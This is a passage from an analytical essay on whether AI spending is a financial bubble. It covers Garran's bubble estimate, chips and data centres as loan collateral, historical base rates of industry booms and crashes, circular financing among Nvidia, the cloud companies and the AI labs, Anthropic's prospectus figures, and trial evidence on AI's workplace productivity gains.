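The most quoted comparison with 2008 comes from Julien Garran, an analyst at the research firm MacroStrategy Partnership. In October 2025 he told clients that AI was a bubble 17 times the size of the dot-com bubble and four times the size of the subprime one. Goldstein's *The AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com frenzy* explains how Garran measured it.

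Garran starts from an idea of the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. In Garran's version, an economy uses its money well when the average company's borrowing rate is about two percentage points above the economy's growth rate, before subtracting inflation. If the economy grows by 5 per cent, companies should pay about 7 per cent. If they pay only 5 per cent, they will borrow for projects that aren't worth doing. Garran converts this shortfall into misdirected investment as a share of GDP. PC Gamer's *Fabulous news everyone* gives the results as about 18 per cent before the 2008 crash and 65 per cent in 2025. The second figure is 3.6 times the first, which rounds to four.

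Garran's calculation covers housing, offices, venture capital and NFTs (digital collectibles) as well as AI. Azeem Azhar puts spending on AI data centres in 2025 at $400 billion, a little over 1 per cent of American GDP. Even if companies spent at that rate for ten years and wasted every dollar, the total would be about 13 per cent of GDP, so most of Garran's 65 per cent must come from something other than AI. For the AI portion, too, Garran measures how cheap borrowing was and infers that companies spent the money badly, without checking what they bought.

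Garran also argued that language models were barely improving anymore, however much companies spent on training them. That claim now looks wrong, because the coding agents that changed Ben Thompson's mind about an AI bubble arrived two months later.

The better argument behind the number is that low interest rates encourage people to finance projects that would look foolish at higher rates. Big technology companies borrowed cheaply for years. David Roberts of the investment firm Nedgroup tells Authers that this debt was "too cheap, so they got away with it", and that the companies now need revenue to satisfy lenders. That is a reason to worry about AI debt, but it doesn't show that AI is four times as large as the subprime bubble.

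### Houses and data centres as security for a loan

Authers's comparison of data centres with houses is weakest on what happens after a default. People always need somewhere to live, so a lender who repossesses a house has many possible buyers. An AI data centre has far fewer possible tenants. Outside the largest cloud companies, Zitron struggled to find customers spending more than $50 million a year on compute, other than the leading labs and the hyperscalers. If a big tenant left, the owner might not find a replacement of similar size.

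On the other hand, the tenant may be much richer than a subprime borrower. Several of Zitron's examples involve data centres for Meta, which makes large profits from advertising and can pay rent even if its AI products fail. The comparison with subprime lending works better for data centres that rely on an AI lab with heavy losses, and better still for those with no tenant. Another difference is that a financing vehicle with one tenant depends entirely on that tenant, whereas a mortgage pool has thousands of borrowers, so no single default does much harm.

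Houses last for generations and their prices can recover, so a lender who might take a heavy loss by selling a repossessed house during a panic may get everything back if it can wait. Waiting makes things worse for a lender whose collateral is chips, because chips become obsolete. Morgan Stanley analysts named obsolescence among the risks to Oracle's debt, according to DSHR's Blog.

Suppose a lender provides $70 toward chips that cost $100 and lose 30 per cent of their value each year. If the borrower repays the loan in equal parts over five years, the chips are always worth more than the remaining debt:

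| End of year | Value of the chips | Debt if repaid over five years | Debt if the borrower pays only interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70 | $56 | $70 |
| 2 | $49 | $42 | $70 |
| 3 | $34 | $28 | $70 |

Chips age fast, but they can be reasonable security for a loan that is repaid quickly. If the borrower pays only interest and plans to refinance later, the lender has too little security by the second year, and the borrower will have to find someone to lend $70 against chips worth $49. Even with quick repayment, if a better chip comes out and the old ones lose half their value in the first year, they are worth $50 against a debt of $56. The building and its power supply should last much longer than the chips, so a lender with a claim on those as well is safer, provided somebody still wants a data centre there.

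## The case that historical comparisons settle little

People who compare AI with Beanie Babies, dot-com shares and mortgage CDOs have picked three booms known to have ended badly. Critics of such comparisons argue that bubbles are hard to recognise before they burst, that the famous examples are a biased sample, and that "bubble" covers events with very different consequences for society.

### Recognising a bubble in advance

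Eugene Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1991) argues that an analyst needs a model of the right price to test whether a price is wrong, so every test of the market is also a test of the model. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem, and he bases his warning about shares that look overpriced on it.

Suppose a share pays $5 a year for ever and trades at $100. An analyst who assumes that investors require a return of 10 per cent a year values it at $50 and calls the rest a bubble. But if investors have become willing to accept 5 per cent, $100 is the right price. If the price then falls to $50 while the dividend stays the same, the analyst sees a bubble bursting, while a defender of the market sees investors requiring 10 per cent again. Both explanations fit every price along the way.

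Better models haven't removed the difficulty. In the best-known one, the Capital Asset Pricing Model, a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the whole market. Actual returns don't fit that pattern, and Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* points out that this may be because the market is getting prices wrong, the model is wrong, or both.

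Some evidence of mispricing depends little on a model of what shares should be worth. Palm's shares cost far less when bought through 3Com than when bought directly, which was clear without estimating Palm's value. Fama thought that studies of how prices react to a particular announcement came closest to testing market efficiency alone, and in 1991 he found that they mostly supported it. The later study of companies that took ".com" names is of this kind, and its results were evidence against efficiency. But most claims that AI shares are overpriced depend on a forecast of profits, and even statistical tests for runaway prices rely on an assumption about how a properly valued share would behave.

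Jason Furman's experience with Tesla shows how an apparently obvious comparison can fail. When he called it a bubble in April 2017, Tesla was making fewer than 100,000 cars a year, while Ford and General Motors made about 10 million. Its shares have since risen by about 2,000 per cent and would have to fall by more than 95 per cent to return to the price he had thought insane. He told Krugman that no collapse could now prove him right.

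Furman may be too hard on himself. Suppose that in 2017 Tesla had a 1 per cent chance of becoming 21 times as valuable and would otherwise have become worthless. Its shares would then have been worth about a fifth of their price, and the later rise would have been luck. Still, the rise suggests that the number of cars Tesla made was a poor guide to what its investors were paying for. Critics who compare this year's AI spending with this year's AI revenue are using a similar measure. Furman keeps his savings in a global index fund, which holds the AI companies among many others.

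Owen Lamont, who helped document the Palm anomaly, is more willing to make the comparison. He thinks 2026 looks like 1999 but grants that by 2031 today's prices may look like another triumph for efficient markets (Fortune, 2026).

### Counting the booms that did not crash

Fama has also complained that people are always calling prices too high. "When they turn out to be right, we anoint them", he said in a 2010 interview quoted by Econlib, while those who turn out to be wrong are forgotten. In May 2026 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, explained his unease about markets by citing 1972, 1986, 2000 and 2007, all years when confidence was high shortly before trouble. A fair test of whether high confidence predicts trouble would also include the years when none followed.

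*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) ran a test of this kind. It is the source of the 40 American booms mentioned earlier, 21 of which ended in a crash, meaning a fall of at least 40 per cent within two years. It divided listed companies into 48 industries and counted a boom only if an industry's shares had doubled and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points.

Software companies qualified three times, in 1978, 1992 and March 1999. Their shares gained another 128 per cent in the two years after the first occasion and 42 per cent in the two years after the second. After the third, they rose 59 per cent in 11 months and then crashed. Anyone who knew only the third case would have expected the first two to end in a crash as well.

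Greenwood and colleagues repeated the exercise for 38 other countries and for smaller and larger rises:

| Two-year rise, both in itself and relative to the market | US booms | Share that crashed | Booms elsewhere | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period, boom or not | – | 14% | – | 24% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

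An American industry whose shares had doubled was nearly four times as likely as usual to crash. Yet on average its shares did no worse than the market over the next two years, because the booms that continued made up for those that crashed. Fama is right that a doubling in price doesn't by itself predict poor returns, though average returns looked worse after the steepest rises.

Three stories about crashes can't produce a crash rate like 53 per cent, because they leave out the booms that carried on. They also can't show which features of a boom are warnings. Suppose a feature appeared in 14 of the 21 booms that crashed and in 6 of the 19 that did not. An industry with that feature would have had a 70 per cent chance of crashing. If all 40 booms had the feature, the chance would still be 53 per cent, however striking the feature looked in the famous cases.

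Theories of speculation predict heavy trading, and the Palm episode had plenty of it, but shares changed hands just as quickly in the American booms that continued as in those that crashed. Sales growth did little to distinguish the two groups either, since sales grew fast in all of these industries. Fast-growing revenue is good for AI companies, but on this evidence it doesn't indicate that the boom will last.

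Greenwood told KALW (2026) that he and his colleagues had hoped to find "some amazing marker of a bubble". They found several modest ones instead. Booms were more likely to crash if the shares had become more volatile, if the rise had sped up in its second year, if newer companies had gained more than older ones, and if the whole market was expensive relative to profits. In the booms that crashed, more companies had also issued a substantial number of new shares in the past year, 34 per cent compared with 22 per cent in the others. That measure counts companies rather than dollars, so a single huge offering like Anthropic's would barely affect it.

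These signs partly answer Fama, who defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Greenwood and colleagues think they can predict declines well enough to meet that standard, but the peak is much harder to predict. Even in the 21 booms that crashed, prices rose by another 30 per cent on average before peaking. An investor who sold at the first warning usually missed some months of further gains, and one who sold short could have gone bankrupt.

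The sample is also smaller than it looks, because eight of the 21 crashes come from two episodes, the boom before 1929 and the dot-com years. Greenwood and colleagues tested 11 possible warning signs, enough that one or two could look useful by chance. In the American data, at most three passed the strictest correction for this.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, tested Greenwood and colleagues' results on industries from 1871 to 1938 and also found that prices were roughly flat, on average, after a boom. But in their data, an industry that has doubled in a year is more likely than usual both to crash and to boom again, whereas Greenwood and colleagues found no increase in further booms. A higher chance of a crash alone would make the shares a worse bet than before, but if the chance of another boom also rises, the shares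 are riskier without necessarily being overpriced.

For the American market as a whole, Goetzmann and colleagues counted 394 months since 1792 in which large companies' shares stood at least 50 per cent above their level three years earlier. After 144 of those months, prices rose another 50 per cent within five years, and after 50 of them, prices lost the entire earlier gain. The three-year periods overlap, so the counts represent far fewer separate events.

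The investor Jeremy Grantham gets a much gloomier result. In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026) reports that his firm studied more than 300 cases in which an asset's price rose far above its long-term trend, and found only a few "genuine paradigm shifts". He expects American shares to return to trend "sooner or later". Much of the gap between his result and the others probably comes from the lack of a deadline, which means his forecast can hardly fail. Greenwood and colleagues allowed two years for a crash.

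Talk of a bubble also isn't evidence of one. The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025) summarises a study by Christian Stolborg and Greenwood of individual American shares that soared and then crashed. In those cases the press rarely used the word "bubble", even during the crash, and analysts forecast exceptional profits. Unusually, people have been calling AI a bubble for years. That is mildly reassuring at best, since a study of crashes doesn't show how often the press gave false alarms.

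None of these base rates transfers directly to AI, because AI is not an industry as these studies define one. It includes parts of the chip and cloud businesses as well as labs that have no daily share price. The figures also describe shareholders' results, so a lender to a data centre or a company that pays for a coding agent needs different evidence.

### Bubbles that leave something behind

Even if AI is a bubble, the spending may do some lasting good. The economist Carlota Perez made the best-known argument for this in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). In her account, a new technology starts with an installation phase, when speculators pay for railways, power lines or cables that may never earn back their cost. That phase ends in a crash, and other businesses then use the infrastructure in a deployment period.

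Ben Thompson applied her account to AI in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, written when he still thought AI was a bubble. His main precedent is the optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s. They laid far more than traffic justified and many went bankrupt, which left later internet companies with almost free capacity.

Thompson also draws on *Boom*, by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, which distinguishes two kinds of bubble. An inflection bubble forms when investors bet that the future will be very different from the past. They backed Amazon because it had unlimited shelf space, unlike any bookshop. A mean-reversion bubble involves small improvements on something familiar. Subprime mortgage securities are the standard example, and many of their buyers wanted only slightly more interest than government bonds paid.

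Hobart and Huber think inflection bubbles are useful because they get many people to invest in the same future at once. In the 1990s, this made each investment less risky than it would have been alone. Internet providers made online shops a better idea, the shops supported advertising, and advertising paid for free websites, which gave people more reason to pay an internet provider.

How much AI investment would leave behind after a crash depends largely on what the money buys. Thompson worried that chips would have little lasting value, because most hyperscalers write them off over five years and they may not stay useful even that long. He was more hopeful about chip factories and electricity. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, has described data-centre space and power as assets that last 15 to 20 years. Cheap power left over from a crash would help many industries, but old chips might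 not be useful to anyone for long.

The two categories are easier to apply in hindsight. Webvan was as much a bet on a different future as Amazon was. An episode can also belong to both, since the technology may be revolutionary while the loans behind it carry ordinary credit risk. It is also unclear whether progress needs a bubble. Thompson contrasts AI with virtual reality, which Meta has funded largely from its own profits. From late 2020, Meta's virtual reality division took in $10.8 billion and spent $83.2 billion. Thompson wonders whether many start-ups would have done better, but perhaps few people want the headsets.

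AI may not follow Perez's pattern, in which building runs far ahead of revenue. In 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson became less confident that AI was a bubble because its revenue had surged along with the spending.

Even if Perez is right, investors can take little comfort from her argument. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a network and goes bankrupt, and a new owner buys the network for $1 billion. To earn a 10 per cent return, the first owner needed an annual profit of $1 billion. The second needs only $100 million, so it can charge customers much less. Users get a cheap service because the original investors lost $9 billion. Society may benefit overall, but that gives nobody a reason to buy AI shares at today's prices or to lend against a data centre.

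### From an analogy to a test

A past boom can still suggest how things might go wrong, and analysts can then look for the same mechanism in AI. The failure of "Get Big Fast" is a reason to check how easily AI customers can switch suppliers. The losses on mortgage CDOs are a reason to check how many data-centre loans depend on the same few tenants. That CDOs bought so much of one another's debt is a reason to ask who pays the AI labs and where those customers get their money.

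## Does the money paid for AI services come from outside the AI industry?

A company can use every token it buys and still be paying with an investor's money. Suppose a start-up raises $10 million from a venture fund, spends $2 million of it on AI models, and sells its product for less than it costs to make. The start-up uses the tokens for useful work and nobody resells them, so its spending counts as real demand in Neil Movva's sense. But if the fund won't invest again, the start-up closes and stops buying tokens, even if the models were good.

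Much of the disagreement about AI investment is over this question. Defenders mostly ask whether customers use what they buy, while critics such as Ed Zitron ask where the customers got the money. Both sides can be right about the same sale, because a customer can use a service and still pay for it with money that came from the AI industry.

### Revenue that disappeared after 2000

Yahoo ran one of the most visited websites of the late 1990s and made most of its money from advertising. Many of its advertisers were internet start-ups funded by venture capital. Paul Graham, a programmer who sold his start-up to Yahoo in 1998, later wrote that Yahoo's growth encouraged investors to fund more internet start-ups, which spent the money on advertising with Yahoo and made it grow faster still. When that funding dropped sharply, Yahoo's revenue fell from $1.11 billion in 2000 to $717 million in 2001.

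AOL, then the largest American internet provider, sold advertising to start-ups too, and sometimes supplied the money itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, accused AOL of giving other companies the means to buy advertisements they would not otherwise have bought, and AOL's parent company paid $300 million in 2005 to settle. AOL's advertising revenue had fallen by about two-fifths in 2002.

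Makers of telephone equipment lent their customers money. By 2000 Lucent had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of a year's sales. It agreed to lend one of them, a young phone company called Winstar, up to $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and Lucent lost both a customer and much of its loan. Excluding divisions it spun off, Lucent's sales fell from about $29 billion in fiscal 2000 to $12 billion in fiscal 2002. Sales at Nortel, a Canadian rival that also lent to customers, fell by more than 60 per cent over about the same period.

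Network operators such as Global Crossing and Qwest swapped capacity with one another. If two operators each pay the other $100 million to use some cable, neither gains any cash. But if an operator counts the $100 million it received as revenue immediately and spreads its own payment over 20 years, its first-year profit rises by $95 million. Qwest booked such receipts as revenue immediately, and Global Crossing included them in the adjusted figures it gave investors. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. In 2004 the SEC accused Qwest of having fraudulently booked more than $3.8 billion of revenue over three years, partly through such deals.

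The swaps were the worst of these practices because the operators often had no use for what they bought, whereas Winstar received working equipment and people saw the advertisements on Yahoo. Lucent's sales never recovered. Yahoo's revenue did, and by 2003 it was $1.6 billion, well above the 2000 level, because profitable companies had replaced the start-ups as advertisers.

### Following $100 around the loop

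In circular financing, a supplier funds its own customer. For example, a chipmaker pays $100 for shares in an AI lab. The lab pays the $100 to a cloud company for compute, and the cloud company spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The lab reports a $100 expense and no revenue. The chipmaker and the cloud company each report $100 of revenue, although no customer outside the AI industry has paid anything.

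Suppose the chipmaker invests another $100, but an outside customer also pays the lab $30 for its services. The lab spends the whole $130 on compute, and the cloud company again spends all it receives on chips.

| | No outside customer | Outside customer pays $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's revenue | $0 | $30 |
| Cloud company's revenue | $100 | $130 |
| Chipmaker's revenue | $100 | $130 |
| Total revenue reported | $200 | $290 |
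| Money from outside customers | $0 | $30 |
| Chipmaker's revenue if it had not invested | $0 | $30 |

Revenue adds up to more than final sales in any supply chain, since a miller and a baker both charge for the same flour, so $290 of revenue alongside $30 of outside money is not suspicious in itself. The bottom row is more worrying, because it shows that $100 of the chipmaker's $130 was its own money coming back.

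If the chips in the first round cost $30 to make, the chipmaker has still, in effect, swapped those chips for shares in the lab. That could be an excellent trade if the lab succeeds, but if it fails, the shares become worthless just when the chipmaker loses the lab's orders, which is what happened to Lucent with Winstar.

AI labs also raise money from pension funds and other investors that aren't their suppliers. That money comes from outside the industry, but it isn't revenue from customers, and it can stop as suddenly as investment from suppliers.

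### The deals between suppliers and labs

*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023. Companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. Even if they spent all of that funding on keeping their promises, they would need another $450 billion, plus enough to repay the debt.

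The terms of these deals change often. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which promised to fill data centres with Nvidia's chips, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). By July 2026 there were reports of $600 billion in financing, but in August the two companies signed a deal for Nvidia to guarantee $105 billion of OpenAI's rent. Will Francis, who teaches marketing and AI, tracks such changes on an online map called *Is There an AI Bubble?* (unrelated to the statistical paper of the same name).

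AMD, Nvidia's main rival, agreed in October 2025 to let its customer OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the right in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. It could sell the shares to help pay for the chips, so the deal resembles a large discount.

The cloud companies have invested cash. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia backed Anthropic before it went public (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its prospectus, describes the main holders of its non-voting shares as "strategic business partners". The table below combines Anthropic's minimum payments to cloud companies with investments. The payments are from the prospectus, as reported in Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The investments are listed in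 Zitron's *The AI Demand Bubble* (August 2026) and in *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie*, published in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At.

| Cloud company | Invested in OpenAI | Invested in Anthropic | Least that Anthropic must pay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | About $13 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Google | – | About $13 billion, with up to $30 billion more to come | $121.3 billion |
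| Microsoft | $13 billion | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 | $44.9 billion |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as the companies deliver it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denies that his company's deals are circular. He said in September 2026 that Nvidia puts in a little money and "a lot of money comes back". That reasonably describes some of the cloud deals. Google's investment in Anthropic so far is about 11 per cent of what Anthropic must pay it, and would be about 35 per cent if Google invested the other $30 billion, so most of the money for those payments has to come from elsewhere.

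Amazon's investment in OpenAI could be financing everything OpenAI buys from Amazon for three years. A Barclays analyst, whose estimates Zitron quotes, expects OpenAI to spend $44 billion on Amazon's cloud from 2026 to 2028, and Amazon has invested more than that in OpenAI. OpenAI is free to spend the investment elsewhere, however.

Nvidia's own exposure is no longer small either. Its stakes in customers were worth $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier, according to Francis's map. That is about a quarter of Nvidia's annual sales at its latest quarterly rate, a share similar to that of Lucent's commitments in 2000, and the guarantee to OpenAI roughly doubles the exposure. Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was, and the $99 billion is what the stakes are worth now, not what Nvidia paid for them. But the stakes would lose value just when Nvidia could no longer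 count on the revenue tied to them, a danger the IMF warns of and calls "wrong-way risk".

### Zitron's case that outside demand is small

Amazon, Google and Microsoft reported record growth in their cloud results for the spring of 2026, and newspapers took this as proof that AI spending was paying off. None of the three publishes a full breakdown of its AI revenue, so Zitron collected analysts' estimates of the share of that revenue that comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Barclays puts the two labs' share of Amazon's AI revenue at 73 per cent in 2026, and Wells Fargo puts their share of Microsoft's at 70 per cent or more. UBS expects them to supply 28 per cent of all Google Cloud revenue, not just its AI revenue, in 2026 and about 49 per cent in 2027.

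Zitron argues that neither lab can pay these bills from its own earnings. Both depend on investors, including the three cloud companies, which have provided $77 billion. In his view, the cloud companies are paying themselves and reporting the result as growth. Barclays expects Amazon to have only $8.5 billion of AI revenue from customers other than the two labs in 2026, when it plans $220 billion of capital expenditure.

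Barclays estimates that the labs' share will be 75 per cent in 2028, slightly higher than today. If demand from other companies were as strong as people say, that share should be falling by now. Zitron also points to Microsoft's AI assistant for its office software, which Wells Fargo thinks brought in about $3.9 billion in the year to June 2026. With 30 million paid seats, that is only about $130 a seat. If Microsoft, with its huge sales force, can't charge more for an addition to software that most offices already use, he doubts that smaller companies will do better.

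Zitron also does not accept that the labs' customers are independent. Where's Your Ed At's *AI's Circular Psychosis* describes AI start-ups as feeders that pass venture capital on to the labs. In August 2025 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was reportedly spending all of its revenue on Anthropic's models. Harvey, which makes a tool for lawyers, raised $960 million in about a year, and Zitron says most of its costs went to the two labs. He therefore expects that either investors will have to support the labs for ever or one of the labs will fail, removing half or more of the demand for AI compute.

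The three companies do get much of their AI revenue from the labs, though probably less than Zitron says. In the UBS figures he quotes for 2026, Google receives $35.6 billion from the labs for compute and $28.3 billion from its platform for selling access to models. That puts the labs' share of Google's AI revenue at about 56 per cent, compared with the 70 per cent or more that he assumes. The estimates for all three companies add up to about $130 billion of AI revenue, of which 60 to 65 per cent comes from the labs. These totals are rough because they combine several analysts' methods and Microsoft's financial year ends in June.

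Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, has said that 90 per cent of its cloud revenue comes from outside the two labs. Zitron is right that this is weak evidence, since Microsoft counts office software and part of LinkedIn as cloud revenue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) is better evidence that there are other users, but it measures the use of computing power, not revenue. Meta and Google run many chips for their own products, and those chips earn no cloud revenue.

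The weakest step in Zitron's argument is inferring a lack of demand from the concentration of revenue in a few customers. Two airlines may account for most of an airport's income, but passengers still pay for the flights. Losing one airline would endanger the airport, but that risk doesn't show how many people want to fly. Zitron also counts sales of Anthropic's models through Google's and Amazon's platforms as dependence on the labs. Those sales do depend on the labs, but the money comes from the companies buying the models, many of which have no other connection to the AI industry.

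### Who pays the labs

Anthropic's prospectus, which became public two months after Zitron's article, is the best evidence on where a lab's money comes from. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a research firm, summarises its figures to the end of September 2026. Revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, and compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion. Day-to-day operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, so customers' payments covered Anthropic's compute and other running costs. Zitron's claim that both labs need investors to pay their cloud bills was wrong about Anthropic for that period.

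Anthropic also relies less on its largest customers than it did. In 2025 two unnamed customers each supplied 12 per cent of its revenue, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* ("Anthropic's prospectus tells all"; 程, 2026), an article on the Chinese site ifeng. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer supplied more than 10 per cent, although the top five together supplied about 25 per cent. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue.

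These figures don't separate venture-funded customers from the rest, but they do limit how much the start-ups can matter. If Harvey had paid Anthropic its entire $960 million, that would have been less than 3 per cent of Anthropic's nine-month revenue. Without its five largest customers, Anthropic would still have received about $25 billion, well above its compute bill. Losing every venture-funded customer would have left that bill uncovered only if those customers supplied more than two-fifths of revenue.

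Cursor is also a less clear example than Zitron suggests. A company that spends all its revenue on Anthropic's models is passing on what its own customers paid, presumably mostly programmers and their employers, while its investors cover salaries and everything else. But without the investors' money, Cursor would have to charge more and would sell less, so some of the demand exists only at a price that loses money, as with the dog food from Pets.com.

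OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts. It has many users outside the AI industry. More than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week by August 2026, according to Sacra, though not all of them pay. In court, OpenAI estimated that it would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, as much as Amazon has invested in it. Where's Your Ed At's *Don't Look Up* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of the year. Investors have since become choosier. Francis's map shows that by 10 November OpenAI had raised $11 billion in a funding round it first planned at $30 billion. Zitron's argument is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

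Even at Anthropic, customers' current use explains only part of the demand for compute. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that running the models for customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Sacra's figures imply that it spent about $9 billion in total on compute and infrastructure in those months. Much of the difference went on developing future models. Outside customers paid Anthropic enough to cover this spending, but the company chose to develop those models and could spend much less if it stopped trying to build better ones.

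Anthropic's bills are about to grow. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after spending $5 billion on expensive short-term compute. Its commitments for the following 12 months came to $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. It has ample cash from investors to cover a shortfall for a while, but after that it will need either much more revenue or more of their money.

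Customers who pay from their own earnings don't need a new funding round to keep buying, but many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of services that it had yet to deliver. Anthropic had promised to pay its suppliers about $895 billion, roughly half of it due before 2031.

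## Do customers get their money's worth from AI?

Customers who can leave an AI lab at short notice will keep paying only while they think the service is worth the money. Many have paid more every quarter, which shows that they expect a benefit. Defenders of AI investment also take this as proof that customers get value, but the benefit may never arrive or may be worth less than the price. Even delighted customers may be paying less than the service costs to supply.

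Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 a month for an AI tool because it expects to save 20 hours of work worth $100 an hour. The tool saves only eight hours, worth $800, so the firm loses $200. If the supplier spends $1,500 a month on compute to provide the tool, it loses $500 too. A researcher who asked the firm only whether it used the tool and whether the tool saved time would hear yes to both questions and miss both losses.

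### Trials of AI at work

The best evidence of benefit comes from comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 per cent less time, and graders marked their work 18 per cent higher.

Studies inside companies have found smaller gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. Novices gained about twice that, and the most experienced agents gained almost nothing. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, programmers with an AI coding assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a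 margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The 16 programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. A manager who had asked them whether the tool was worth paying for would have been badly misled.

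In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, programmers from the first study now worked about 18 per cent faster with AI and new recruits about 4 per cent faster, although neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gains were larger, because between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks where it helped most.

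Whether gains of this size justify the price depends on what the employer pays. Ramp, which issues payment cards to American businesses, publishes monthly figures on their spending. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). If an hour of work is worth $50, the firm breaks even when AI saves each employee about 20 minutes a month. The top 1 per cent of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee. To justify that for someone who costs $20,000 a month to employ, AI would have to raise their output by about half, well beyond what the trials found. Some of that money probably pays for AI inside the products those firms sell, but they are still making a much bigger bet than the median firm.

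### Why company accounts show so little

Gains on individual tasks have been hard to find in companies' overall results. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers and matched their answers to official pay records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but the study found no detectable effect on their pay or hours. *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from February 2026, reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, yet more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

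These results are compatible with the trials. If a fifth of a company's staff become 15 per cent faster at a third of their work, the company's output rises by only 1 per cent, and few executives could distinguish that from the effects of other changes. Some of the saved time may also go into checking the AI's work or taking longer breaks.

Large American companies that use Anthropic's models spend, on average, less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on them, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* ("SemiAnalysis reads Anthropic's prospectus"), an account of a discussion at the research firm SemiAnalysis. A company that spends that much breaks even if AI lowers its costs by a thousandth. No survey of executives could detect so small a saving, so a survey finding of "no effect on productivity" doesn't mean that the purchase lost money.

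The consultancy Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that AI had saved them much less than they had projected, although most planned to spend more. "The technology worked. The value didn't arrive", Bain concluded, as quoted in Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble*. The survey shows that buyers expected too much, but their savings could still exceed the price, and a company may gain from faster or better work without cutting costs.

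The figure that sceptics quote most is that 95 per cent of corporate AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that researchers at MIT's Project NANDA released in the summer of 2025. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. The 95 per cent refers to AI tools built or bought for a particular business task:

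| Stage | Share of organisations, task-specific tools |
|---|---|
| Looked into such a tool | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% |
| Put it into use, with a lasting effect on productivity or profit | 5% |

The 5 per cent is a share of all the organisations, most of which never ran a pilot. Of those that did, a quarter succeeded. More organisations, about 40 per cent, put a general chatbot such as ChatGPT into use.

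Critics also objected that people met at conferences are not a representative sample, and that the report counted a project as a failure if its benefits were not measurable soon afterwards. Project NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommended that companies buy similar systems. The report's evidence also predates the coding agents of late 2025. The popular version of the claim is wrong, but the report is reasonable evidence that few companies could point to profits from custom AI tools in mid-2025.

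The same report found that workers at more than 90 per cent of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, often without their employer's knowledge. Nobody made them do this, which suggests they found the chatbots useful.

### What a chatbot is worth to its users

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most someone would pay for a thing and what they actually pay. To estimate it for AI, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson offered Americans money to give up generative AI for a month. Users wanted $98 on average. Across about 82 million adult users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024. Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* puts the annual value at $172 billion by early that year.

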